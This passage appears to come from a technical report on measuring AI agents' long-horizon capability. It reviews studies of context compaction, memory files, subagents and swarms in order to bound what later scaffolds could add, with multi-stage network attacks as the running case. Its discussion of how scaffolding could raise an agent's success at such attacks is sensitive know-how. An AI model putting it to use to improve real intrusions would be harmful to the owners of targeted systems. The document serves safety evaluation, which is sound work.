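*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows how fragile such a value can be. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, worked through 400 short records, numbering each one and doing a small calculation on it. Without any added text, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. When a block of irrelevant text came before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, while accuracy on the calculations showed no clear change. The context was far from full. At step 100 the prompt was about 6,700 tokens, only 800 more than without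 the block.

Once the count was wrong, it usually stayed wrong. Serval added 10 to the model's previous answer once, and the error persisted in all 20 runs. When the model got a reminder of the correct count before every record, none of 20 runs had a numbering error, compared with 15 of 20 without the reminder and 19 of 20 with neutral text of the same length. When it got only a single reminder after the first error, the count never became correct again in 5 of 15 runs.

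If the padding separates the agent from a value it has to update, the agent will fail to track the value, and the failure will look like an effect of length. Evaluators can separate the two effects by repeating the current values after the padding. The experiment used a small model without reasoning, so its result is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a frontier agent.

### Errors left in the environment

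Changing the context can't remove some mistakes because they are in the files, the database or the network. They can also be hard to trace. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. In the plan-filling benchmark that Pakhomov and colleagues used, agents declared 1,074 runs finished, and in 393 of them the plan contained a wrong value that the agent's history listed as successfully entered.

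*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 68 data analysis tasks averaging 33 requests each. The agent worked in a notebook that kept its variables and results from one request to the next. Across five models, accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a task. Later requests depended on earlier results, and no agent tried them from a fresh context, so the drop is not an estimate of the long-context penalty.

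The breakdown of the errors is more informative. Problems specific to long tasks accounted for 52% to 69% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. In the largest group, the work was correct in itself but built on a wrong earlier result. Forgetting information was less common. A better summary would have done little to help an agent whose table was already wrong, unless it also prompted the agent to check the table.

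Xu and colleagues also tested a reset with GPT-5.4. Once per task, they cleared the notebook's variables and results but kept the conversation, so the agent had to rebuild what it needed. The reset helped slightly on tasks where the agent had been getting less than 70% of the later requests right, but hurt substantially on tasks where it had been doing better. They conclude that a reset removes good results along with corrupted ones.

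That is plausible, but chance would produce some of the same pattern. Xu and colleagues grouped the tasks by their scores in the run without a reset, and unusually low or high scores tend to move back toward the average on a second attempt. A second run without a reset would show how much of the change to expect from chance alone. The experiment also clears the environment and keeps the history. A bound needs a test that clears the history and keeps the notebook, which would show how much a fresh context helps an agent whose earlier errors are still in the notebook.

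### The number of dependent steps

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, argues that long tasks fail because of the number of steps, not the length of the context. Nine models had to keep account balances, follow a variable through a series of changes, or apply edits to a short string, with up to 32 operations. They received the instructions one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, or all at once. (Mittal calls the last version "padded", but it contains no filler.)

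Shortening the history made the decline steeper. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the full history and 0.50 with the shortened one. At those rates, a model that succeeds 90% of the time with 2 steps would succeed 61% of the time with 32 steps and a full history, but only 36% with a shortened one. Giving all the instructions at once produced about the same rate of decline as the full history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline and warns against cutting the context to save money.

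The result is a reason to be wary of crude compression, but it doesn't show that compression in general makes agents worse. The shortened history contained only a carried-forward state and a window of recent turns, so if the state was wrong or incomplete, the model no longer had the older turns it needed to correct that state. Sinha and colleagues found that a similar window of recent turns improved accuracy for Gemma 3 12B on a task where the latest answer contained everything the model needed. Both results make sense if the effect of compression depends on whether it keeps the necessary information.

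The models and tasks also limit the conclusion. The open models ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to DeepSeek-V3, and the commercial ones were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, all small or old by the end of 2026. Mittal compared full and shortened histories on only three of the four tasks, leaving out the one in which the agent used tools to follow a hidden chain. On that task, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 100% at 4 links to 27% at 16.

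Step count can't be the whole explanation, even in Mittal's own data. If every step carried the same risk of error, accuracy per step would stay level through a run, but in the longer runs it fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Something about the history or earlier errors was making later steps harder. The paper's forecasts for well-known benchmarks are unsafe to reuse. It predicts 42% success from an average reliability of 61% per step over eight steps, but 0.61 to the eighth power is only 2%.

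Having more steps lowers full-run scores even without a long-context penalty, as in the earlier eight-stage example. But the number of steps can't explain a difference within the matched comparison, because the agent has the same stage left to complete in every version.

### What context management could recover

Starting a stage from a fresh context removes the performance loss caused by a long context and by seeing old mistakes, provided the hand-off note contains what the stage needs. An evaluator should assume that later scaffolds could recover all of this loss, because any method that keeps the context short and relevant directly addresses both causes.

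Losses from carried values are only partly recoverable. Serval's reminders worked because the experimenter's program knew the correct count. A scaffold can do the same for anything a program can read from the tool results, such as a password or a list of addresses. But it has no correct answer to supply when the model has to reach a conclusion itself, such as which of three servers holds the data it needs, so if the model gets that wrong, the scaffold will preserve the mistake.

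Better context management can also help an agent repair its environment, as long as the record of what happened is accurate. In the plan-filling test, the note naming the error raised the share of correct entries to only 66%, although the people who wrote the note already knew the right answer. Even good notes can't undo the damage if the agent has tripped an alarm or deleted the only copy of a file.

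Summaries and memory can't change the number of steps a task requires. Scaffolds can still reduce it by moving repetitive work into code, as programmatic tool calling did in LOCA-bench. That changes the agent's tools as well as its context, so evaluators have to include it in the stage trials. Otherwise the fresh-context success rate and any bound based on it will be too low.

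## Testing with better compaction and memory

An evaluator who has measured a long-context penalty can try to reduce it by giving the same model better compaction and memory. If the score rises, the earlier test understated what the model can do, but if it doesn't, the evaluator still has to show that the new settings were good. Published experiments report gains ranging from almost nothing to more than 20 points. Much of the variation depends on whether the agent's progress is saved in files or exists only in the context window.

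### How the methods work

Most scaffolds compact the history, by various methods, when it reaches a set number of tokens. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual trigger at 90–95% of the context window. Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations, uses 90% unless the evaluator changes it.

| Method | What leaves the context | Who decides what to keep | What survives on disk |
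|---|---|---|---|
| Self-summarisation | The whole history, sometimes except the last few steps | The tested model | Files the agent made while working |
| Clearing | Old tool outputs | A fixed rule | Files the agent made while working |
| Saved history | The whole history | The tested model, in its summary | Those files and a complete record |
| Memory files | Whatever the accompanying method removes | The tested model, in its notes | Those files and the notes |

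Self-summarisation is the default in most agent software. The scaffold prompts the model to summarise its work, then opens a fresh context with the standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue. The summary is usually meant to cover what the agent has done, what remains and which constraints still apply. A stricter prompt in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) requires separate headings for decisions, unfinished work, rules, pending requests and exact identifiers, with addresses, ports and file names copied exactly. Exact copying could matter a great deal in a network attack, because an address with even a small error won't work.

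Scaffolds also differ in whether the original task text survives compaction. Inspect keeps it, but in the scaffold Salle and colleagues used, the text survives only if the summary repeats it. On one benchmark, the first summary left out an average of about one of the task's three rules against cheating, and the tenth left out nearly two. Agents broke rules slightly more often after a summary had dropped them, but the difference could be due to chance. An evaluator can avoid the problem by keeping the task text outside the summary.

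Salle and colleagues tested a version of clearing that keeps the latest 40,000 tokens of tool output and replaces older output with a placeholder. The agent can still see its old commands and repeat them if it needs the results. In 2025, Anthropic reported that clearing improved performance by 29% on an internal search test, and by 39% when the agent also had memory files. In a related test, clearing let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have failed when the context ran out, so part of the gain may come from letting runs continue.

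A scaffold can save the full history by writing every message and tool result to a file before compaction and giving the file's location in the summary. This loses nothing, but the agent will look there only if it suspects that something is missing. A scaffold can also let the model write its own memory files, and Inspect warns the model shortly before compaction to save decisions, discoveries and next steps. These files are short enough to read routinely, but they contain only what the model chose to save.

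### Five methods in one scaffold

Salle and colleagues compared methods in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, to keep the tools and instructions the same. They used three benchmarks with long tasks: reproducing the code behind a machine-learning paper (PaperBench), rebuilding a program from its behaviour and documentation (ProgramBench), and training a small language model to score better on a test (PostTrainBench). They tested self-summarisation, clearing and a saved history, as well as deleting the model's old reasoning before the summary and having a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summary.

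The first experiment varied the threshold for self-summarisation from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens, scored much the same at every threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 upward, level with the other two. Its ProgramBench scores stayed roughly flat, and the PostTrainBench scores varied too much to tell whether the threshold mattered. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rarely compacted.

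Changing one number produced a large gain of 22 points, but this result rests on very few runs. Salle and colleagues used 3 of PaperBench's 20 papers and made two attempts per paper at each setting. The number of compactions doesn't fully explain the gain. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run, but GPT-5.4 compacted 15 times with no visible loss.

In an earlier cyber test, Irregular compacted GPT-5.3-Codex's history every 100,000 tokens, which is below the lowest threshold in this study. Given this study's result, those scores may understate what the model can do, although compaction could affect network attacks differently from paper replication.

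Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 compacted no more than twice per run on average at the highest threshold. They did no better at that threshold than with frequent compaction, so compaction probably reduced their performance little on these tasks.

Salle and colleagues then compared all five methods at 160,000 tokens. None beat self-summarisation by more than chance could explain. However, GPT-5.3-Codex had done worst at this threshold. An evaluator who fixed the threshold there and tried every method would have concluded that better context management couldn't help, and would have missed the 22-point gain from compacting later.

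*CLIFFCOMPACTION* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) did find a method that beat the default. The method uses fixed rules to drop tool outputs longer than 500 characters, cut each passage of reasoning to 300 characters, and reduce each command to its name and main arguments. At the next compaction, it discards the previous shortened block, so it never compacts text that has already been compacted.

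The new method was tested on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. When the context had to stay under 16,000 tokens, Kimi K2.6 solved 61.4% of tasks with the new method and 55.5% with summaries. Without any compaction, it solved 59.2%. GLM 5.3 Flash, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, solved 76.7% with the new method and 71.0% with summaries at about 45,000 tokens. With summaries at the usual 200,000 tokens, it solved 73.0%. Across both models, about half of the gain over early summaries came from avoiding the harm those summaries do. Compared with no compaction for Kimi and summaries at 200,000 tokens for GLM, the new method's advantage was 2 to 4 points, about as much as scores varied between repeated runs.

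### Summaries written partway through solved tasks

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a much larger loss in *CompAct-Bench*. They collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts: 79 web searches, 96 software fixes and 25 office tasks. They stopped one successful run of each task a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, and had each of twelve models shorten the history to 10% of its length. The original agent then continued from the same environment three times with each shortened history.

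On average, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks. It did best with summaries by Claude Opus 5, at 68.5%, and worst with those by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro, at 46.0%.

The drop from 100% to 56.7% overstates the effect of compaction, because the agent also had a strict limit on actions that the original runs did not have. If the original run took $T$ actions and the summary came after $b$ of them, the agent had $T-b$ left. Even with its full history, an agent retrying the rest of the task would sometimes need more than $T-b$ actions and so fail. If run lengths vary a lot, this could happen about half the time. To separate the two effects, an evaluator would need a baseline with the full history and the same limit.

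In each of the three groups, more than 90% of failures came from running out of actions, which fits this explanation. But a bad summary can also cause the agent to run out of actions by making it repeat work. Among the failed runs, repeated work was 18 percentage points more common when the summary had left out an important fact.

Limiting summaries to 10% of the history was also severe for histories this short. A quarter of the way through a software task, the history averaged 2,300 tokens, so the summary had to fit into about 230 tokens, or roughly 170 words. A normal scaffold wouldn't compact such a short history. Chen and colleagues chose 10% partly because models could reliably write summaries of that length. They did not run the agent with longer summaries, so the study can't show how much the extra space would help.

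The differences between summarisers are more useful to an evaluator than the average loss. The agent, tasks, target length and action limit were the same for all twelve, so the 22-point gap between the best and the worst must come mostly from what the summaries contained. Better summaries can clearly matter when an agent has little room to recover.

One web search task suggests that an agent can do better with a summary than with its full history. After 145 rounds, the agent had no answer and had never opened the right article, although the article had appeared in its search results. GPT-5.6-Sol noticed the article while writing its summary, and in one continuation the agent confirmed the answer in 3 actions. From the same point, the original run had needed 49. With ten of the other eleven summaries, which did not name the article, the agent still succeeded in 9 to 30 actions. An evaluator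 therefore can't assume that an agent with compaction will do no better than one with its full history.

### Progress on disk and progress in the context

Chen and colleagues also continued runs with no history, giving the agent only the task text and the environment. For the software tasks, they did this both with the code as the agent had left it and with the original code. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent finished under the same action limits.

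| What the agent had | Stopped at 25% | Stopped at 50% | Stopped at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: original code, no history | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Software: changed code, no history | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Software: changed code and a summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |
| Web search: no history | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Web search: a summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |

In the software tasks, the changed files contained much of the agent's progress. Late in a run, an agent with no memory of the earlier work still finished 72% of these tasks, and a summary added 14 percentage points. Web searches leave nothing behind in the environment, so the agent depended on the summary for everything it had learned from them. The low scores without history at the 75% mark are partly due to the action limit, which left the agent only a quarter of the original actions to start over.

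Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from how easily the agents could recover information that a summary left out. All three benchmarks that Salle and colleagues used have a fixed goal and a file system, and the agents had hours to reread their own work, so they could usually recover what was missing. The agents in *CompAct-Bench* often had nothing to reread, and when they did, rereading used up some of their limited actions.

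Whether progress is stored on disk can't fully explain how early compaction affects scores. Agents also save their progress in files on PaperBench, yet GPT-5.3-Codex lost 22 points there when it compacted early. The same model's score stayed level on ProgramBench, where the files contain almost everything the agent needs. On PaperBench, an agent may also need to remember why it chose one reading of the paper over another, which the code may not show.

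In a network attack, open logins and planted files persist on the target machines, but a list of failed passwords or a guess about which server matters exists only in the agent's context unless the agent writes it down. An evaluator can measure how much each stage depends on such information by running the stage once with no history and once with a good hand-off note, under a generous action limit. If the success rates are close, the stage needs little information from earlier in the run, and better summaries can't add much by carrying it forward. A large difference means the result depends heavily on the quality of the note, so the evaluator should put more effort into tuning.

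### Compaction learned by training

Developers can also train models to compact well. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward a model's summaries as well as its actions when a run succeeds, so the model learns to write summaries that lead to success. With this training, GLM-4.7-Flash rose from 50.5% to 56.0% on software fixes from SWE-bench Verified. The method is already part of the training of GLM-5.2, a much larger open model.

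A separate test in the same paper is more directly relevant to an upper bound. Li and colleagues kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent but had Qwen3.5-27B write its summaries, and the score rose to 55.5%. Replacing the summariser gave nearly the same gain as training the agent, without changing the agent's weights. The gain is about ten of 200 tasks, so its exact size is uncertain, but a stronger summariser is easy to try.

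Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a more direct signal to the training. A good summary should leave the agent behaving as it would have with the full history. Let $h$ be the full history and $m$ the context after compaction. For each token $a_j$ that the agent then writes, they compare the model's probabilities $\pi$ under the two contexts and add up the differences:

$$D(m) = \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(a_j \mid m, a_{<j}) \,\|\, \pi(a_j \mid h, a_{<j})\big)$$

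Here $a_{<j}$ is everything that has happened since the compaction, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, equal to zero when they match. Training rewards summaries with a low $D$ and also teaches the agent to act on a summary as it would have acted on the full history.

The experiments used Qwen3.5-4B, a small model. The table shows its accuracy with and without compaction.

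| Training | Window and compaction | Web research | Software fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128K, no compaction | 49.2% | 49.8% |
| None | 32K, compaction | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| Task reward only | 32K, compaction | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| RECAP | 32K, compaction | 62.8% | 51.1% |
| Task reward only | 128K, no compaction | 63.8% | 55.5% |

Most of the improvement on web research came from ordinary training on the task, and RECAP added 4.6 points. Rewarding better summaries alone had little effect, lowering accuracy by 1.5 points on research and raising it by 1.1 on software. Training the agent to continue from a summary helped more, and combining the two worked best. Much of the benefit therefore comes from changes to the agent's weights, which a later scaffold can't make.

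Training a model with rewards for task success may also produce more usable summaries than training it to imitate examples. *AutoCompact* (2026) describes a run in which an imitation-trained model wrote a summary that recorded an unresolved syntax error but proposed finishing without fixing it, and the run failed. A version trained on success proposed checking the work first, and its run passed. This is only one pair of runs, but an evaluator reading summaries should look for the same contradiction.

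A bound on the tested weights doesn't cover an agent retrained in these ways, but it must allow for a separately trained summariser, which is part of the scaffold. *SUMONE* (2026) presents a two-billion-parameter summariser that works with different agents. When its developers used it while training a web research agent, the agent scored 0.55, close to the 0.57 it reached with its own summaries, and the average cost per task fell by a quarter.

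*REMORY* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is harder to classify. It adds a trained network that reads the history and its summary and produces up to 4,096 vectors, which the agent receives after the summary as if they were extra tokens. The agent's own weights stay frozen. With this network, Qwen3.8-27B rose from 35.5% to 45.3% on a set of business workflows and from 71.9% to 76.4% on Terminal-Bench. The stronger GLM-5.3-Flash gained 3 to 4 points on two benchmarks, in single runs.

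These results show that an add-on trained after the test can raise the score of the same weights the evaluator tested. Training the add-on requires backpropagating through the model, so an outsider could do it with published weights but not through an ordinary paid service. A bound for an open model therefore has to account for such add-ons. If the model's weights are well protected, the bound can leave out add-ons that outsiders might build.

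### Tuning the settings

The results suggest an order for tuning in which the evaluator starts with self-summarisation, changes one setting at a time, and keeps the better value before changing the next.

| Order | Setting | Values to try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Threshold | 40%, 65% and 90% of the window, and no compaction if the run fits |
| 2 | Summariser | The tested model and the strongest model available |
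| 3 | Text to keep word for word | The task, the last one to three steps, and exact identifiers |
| 4 | Tool outputs | Keep all until compaction, clear the oldest, or shorten by rule |
| 5 | Files | None, memory files with a warning, and a saved history |

The evaluator should test the compaction threshold first because a bad threshold can hide the benefit of the other steps, as it did for GPT-5.3-Codex. The evaluator should retest the threshold after the last step, since a better summariser may make earlier compaction safe.

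More elaborate timing of compaction probably isn't worth the effort. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?*, studied 590 points at which a scaffold had compacted an agent's history. Other researchers had replayed each one with and without the compaction. At 344 of them, the agent made more errors or repeated more calls afterwards. The study tried to predict these harmful cases from the agent's recent behaviour. Its best-scoring predictor, set to block a fifth of all compactions, would have prevented a quarter of the harmful ones, compared with a fifth for random blocking. The study used one model with a window of only 4,096 tokens, so timing could matter more in other setups.

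The development tasks should resemble the final test without sharing its solutions. For a cyber evaluation, that means other multi-stage attacks with long logs and a similar split between progress saved on disk and progress held in the context. Each run should be long enough to compact several times, and the evaluator should check that it does, because many LOCA-bench runs probably never triggered compaction. Tasks that the model solves about half the time are best, since they leave room for a setting to raise or lower the success rate. The token and action limits should be the same for every setting and high enough that few runs reach them. Otherwise the evaluator may choose the setting that saves the most actions, even if a patient attacker would do better with another.

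Tuning also needs many more runs than most published comparisons use. If each of two settings gets $n$ independent runs and the true success rate is $p$, the standard error of the difference between them is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a success rate of 50%, about 41 runs per setting are needed for a 22-point difference to be twice the standard error, and 200 for a 10-point difference. Continuing from the same saved states with each setting can reduce the number of runs needed, because both settings are then tested in equally hard situations.

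Picking the best-scoring of several settings also tends to overstate how good that setting is. If eight settings each had a true success rate of 50% and were run 40 times, the best would look about 11 points better than it is. The evaluator should therefore run the chosen setting again on new tasks. Keeping the inflated score would be cautious, but it would also exaggerate how much the tuning helped.

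A stopping rule has to tell whether scores have stopped improving or there is too little data to detect a gain. The evaluator can decide in advance the largest further gain that wouldn't change the safety conclusion, then stop once two successive rounds of changes have each ruled out a larger gain with 95% confidence. Ruling out a 10-point gain takes about 190 runs per setting if the true difference is zero. AISI paid an average of $10 for each of its long cyber runs, and at that price comparing two settings would cost nearly $4,000. An evaluator who stops after 40 runs per setting can't rule out a gain of about 20 points, even if the two scores are equal.

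### Why good settings fail on another model

Summaries by Claude Haiku 4.5 changed Claude Opus 4.6's PaperBench score by no more than chance could explain, but cut GPT-5.4's from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18. Deleting old reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score to 0.43 and did not hurt the other two. Saving the full history to a file should do no harm, but it coincided with a fall from 0.38 to about 0.24 for GPT-5.3-Codex. With so few runs, some of these differences may be chance, but a setting chosen by testing only Claude would have carried a serious risk of lowering the other models' scores.

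The same threshold also affects models differently because some fill their context faster. At 160,000 tokens, runs averaged 1 compaction for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 5 for Claude Opus 4.6, 15 for GPT-5.4 and 28 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Gemini took fewer steps and its tool outputs were much shorter. An evaluator who copies a threshold from another model should at least check how often the new model compacts.

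Training is another likely cause. A model trained with a 128,000-token window and no compaction became considerably less accurate when Jiang and colleagues made it work in shorter windows with compaction. The model trained with RECAP stayed at 60–63% on web research in windows from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries, or that models with million-token windows may have had more practice at continuing from them, but their data can't separate the two explanations. Developers rarely publish how they train models to write and use summaries, so an evaluator can't predict the right settings for a new model and has to repeat the tuning.

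## Testing with subagents that start from a fresh context

Even with well-tuned compaction and memory, a single agent still carries the history of the whole task. A scaffold can instead give each part of the task to a subagent that starts from a fresh context. In published experiments, delegation has made some nearly impossible tasks feasible but lowered scores on others.

Delegation threatens a bound more directly than better summaries do. After compaction, an agent keeps accumulating text until the next summary. A subagent that receives a hand-off note and attempts one stage is in nearly the same position as an agent in a stage trial, so a full run with subagents is close to a chain of stage trials. In the earlier eight-stage example, a success rate of 80% per stage from a fresh context gave 17% for the whole task, while the 65% per stage seen in a full run gave 3%. Suppose a coordinator,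 the agent that divides up the work, writes an adequate note 95% of the time, and a stage fails without one. Each stage then succeeds 76% of the time and the whole task 11% of the time, more than three times the 3% rate for a full run without subagents.

### Branching and returning

The design closest to an ordinary agent lets the model open a temporary context for a subtask. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, gave an agent two extra tools for this. The branch tool starts a subtask with instructions the agent writes. The return tool ends the subtask and replaces its intermediate steps in the context with a short message about the outcome. The agent can still see the main thread from inside a branch, and the main thread stays short if the agent does most of its reading in branches.

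The tests used Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-sized open model, on 150 research questions from BrowseComp-Plus and 500 software fixes from SWE-bench Verified. The branching and summarising agents worked in a window of about 32,000 tokens and could fill it ten times. A plain agent kept its full history in one window of 327,000 tokens, so all three had the same total token limit.

| Agent | Research, before training | Research, after | Software, before training | Software, after |
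|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 47.8% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 57.4% |
| Summaries | 38.6% | 52.7% | 48.8% | 55.0% |
| Branching | 42.0% | 62.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |

Before training, branching did slightly better than summaries but about 6 points worse than keeping the full history. An evaluator who tested the model at that point would have found that delegation was no better than a long context window. After training, branching did better than keeping the full history, partly because of rewards designed for branching. When trained the same way as the other agents, the branching agent scored 56.7% and 56.4%.

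The untrained model managed branches poorly. On the software tasks, its branches kept to their assigned subtask only 47% of the time, compared with 75% after training. When trained on final success alone, the agent still did long stretches of work in the main thread, or finished a subtask and carried on with the next one in the same branch. A bound on what the untrained model can do still has to cover prompts that make it branch better.

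### Recursive calls over stored text

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a scaffold that keeps a long input out of the model's context by storing it as a variable in a Python session. The scaffold tells the model how long the input is and how to read it. The model then writes code that cuts the text into pieces, calls a model on each piece and saves the answers in other variables. The main context grows slowly because the session returns only a shortened printout.

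The depth setting controls how deeply model calls can be nested. At depth 0, the code can search and rearrange the text but can't call a model. At depth 1, it can call an ordinary model. At greater depths, the called models can run sessions and make calls of their own.

The experiments with GPT-5 included three tests that require increasingly thorough reading. BrowseComp-Plus supplied 1,000 documents totaling 6 to 11 million tokens, but only a few of the documents mattered. OOLONG required the model to classify nearly every entry in a 131,000-token input and combine the results. OOLONG-Pairs required it to search an input of only 32,000 tokens for all the pairs of entries that met a condition. Scores are out of 100, and OOLONG-Pairs gives partial credit.

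| Scaffold | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent, input in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On OOLONG-Pairs, the compaction agent probably never wrote a summary, because the input fits easily into GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens. Its scores of 70.5 and 0.1 therefore probably don't show that summaries lose too much detail when every entry matters. GPT-5 alone also scored 0.1 with the whole text in its context, so the model more likely struggled with the number of comparisons it had to make in one pass.

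Code alone solved much of that problem, since the score at depth 0, without any subagents, was already 43.9. Calls to other models added 14 points at depth 1 and another 18 at depth 3, though the test had only 20 questions. On BrowseComp-Plus, those calls added 3 to 4 points, and the coding agent did best by reading from a file. The compaction score there is a poor guide to what good summaries could achieve, because GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model chosen to save money, wrote the summaries.

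Deeper recursion can also make a model perform worse. Qwen3-Coder scored 48.0 on OOLONG at depth 1 but 26.0 at depth 2, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to syntax errors that spread through the nested calls. With the prompt written for GPT-5, Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls on basic tasks until Zhang and colleagues added a warning. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports similar problems from repeating some of the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, including redundant calls, badly formatted answers and very high token use. A low score with a prompt written for another model is therefore weak evidence that delegation can't help.

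Salle and colleagues point out that the input in these tests was available from the start. An agent attacking a network has to discover most of what it needs, so it can't plan all its calls in advance. It could still use recursion on a large log or a stolen database after copying the file.

### Coordinators and parallel swarms

In a swarm, a coordinator creates subagents, gives each a task and combines their reports. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Kimi Team's technical report on an open model, describes a coordinator that chooses how many subagents to create and what their roles are. Kimi's launch announcement lists limits of 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls.

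The swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a set of hard web research questions, compared with 60.6% for a single agent. But any single-agent run that overflowed the context window counted as a failure. Deleting the history whenever it reached a set length raised the single agent's score to 74.9%, which closed about 14 of the 18 points between it and the swarm.

The remaining 3.5 points are not a fair measure of delegation either, because the swarm had a different budget. Its coordinator could take 15 steps and each subagent up to 100. The Kimi Team reports that the swarm needed fewer "critical steps" than the agent that deleted its history, but this measure counts only the longest-running subagent in each parallel group, so it reflects how long a user would wait rather than the total work the swarm did. The swarm also gained 6 points on WideSearch, where agents collect many facts from the web,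 and 17 points on an in-house benchmark built partly to reward parallel work.

Gains in partial credit may not produce more complete successes. In *WebSwarm* (2026), where all agents used GLM-4.5, a plain swarm raised accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 50.5% to 64.5%, and a more elaborate recursive version reached 68%. The plain swarm also found more of the requested items on two wide-search benchmarks, but its rate of fully correct answers went from 4% to 6% on one and from 4% to about 1% on the other. Both changes are small enough to be chance. If the harmful task requires every stage to succeed, the evaluator should count complete successes.

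The choice of coordinator can matter as much as the choice of workers. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as coordinators of workers from the same pool on eight kinds of task, including maths, fault diagnosis and web research. The coordinators could not use tools or answer the tasks themselves. Average scores ranged from 25 with Qwen3-30B-A3B as coordinator to 50 with GPT-5.4. The worker models scored between 18 and 24 alone.

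These comparisons don't isolate the effect of delegation, because most of the coordinators were not tested alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 was, and it averaged 33 as a coordinator and 24 alone, though as a coordinator it could choose other models as its workers. It scored higher as a coordinator on six kinds of task and lower on two.

An upper bound has to allow for a better coordinator, just as it does for a better summariser. The Kimi Team trained its coordinator while keeping the subagents' weights fixed. Someone could train a coordinator the same way for subagents that run a released model, so an evaluator should run the test with the strongest available coordinator as well as with the tested model as coordinator.

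### A million steps with voting

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, delegated the Towers of Hanoi puzzle to calls to GPT-4.1 mini that each made a single move. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They used 20 disks, for which the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position.

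The scaffold chose each move by a vote among several calls. It sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other, and it threw out answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were more often wrong. The system finished the puzzle without an error.

If each call is right with probability $p$, the winning answer needs a lead of $k$ votes and the task has $s$ steps, the chance of finishing without an error is

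$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that each correct answer competes with a single wrong one. With one error per thousand calls, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 99.9% chance of completing all the moves, compared with practically zero without voting.

Voting would rarely work this well in a network attack, where two successful exploits can look different and each attempt changes the network. But many stages have a clear sign of success, such as a working login, so a coordinator can send a new subagent whenever the last one fails. If a subagent passes a stage 80% of the time, a second independent attempt raises that to 96%, provided the first did no damage. The chance of passing eight such stages in a row then rises from 17% to 72%. Multiplying success rates from single attempts would therefore not give an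 upper bound, and stage trials have to allow as many attempts as the deployed agent could make.

### What limits the gains

Some tasks don't divide cleanly because each part depends on what the agent learned in the previous one. Sun and colleagues trained a version of their agent that could run several branches at once. It read 110 web pages per question, compared with 80 when running one branch at a time, but its score was no better (61.3% versus 62.0%). They suggest that the questions called for following one line of inquiry deeply. An attacker who needs a password before entering the next server would also be unable to divide the work cleanly.

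The coordinator can also divide a task badly. In the recursive experiments, the model's first attempt at dividing an OOLONG task affected the final score, although it often recovered from a poor start. The Kimi Team had to train against both coordinators that did everything themselves and coordinators that created many subagents without giving them meaningful subtasks.

Information can get lost between subagents because each returns only a short report. One subagent might find a list of staff names while another finds a login page that uses those names. If neither report mentions its discovery, the coordinator can't connect them. Gao and colleagues used a language model to grade how well coordinators divided, assigned and combined work, and the coordinators scored lowest overall on combining results. Information and tools can also fail to reach the subagents, as happened with Claude in LOCA-bench.

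The coordinator's context still grows, but more slowly. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, four branches reduced 107,000 tokens of work to 6,000 in the main thread, or about 1,500 per branch. At that rate, a coordinator with a 200,000-token window could delegate about 130 subtasks, totaling roughly 3.5 million tokens of work, before the window filled. A longer attack would require compacting the coordinator's context or adding another layer of coordinators.

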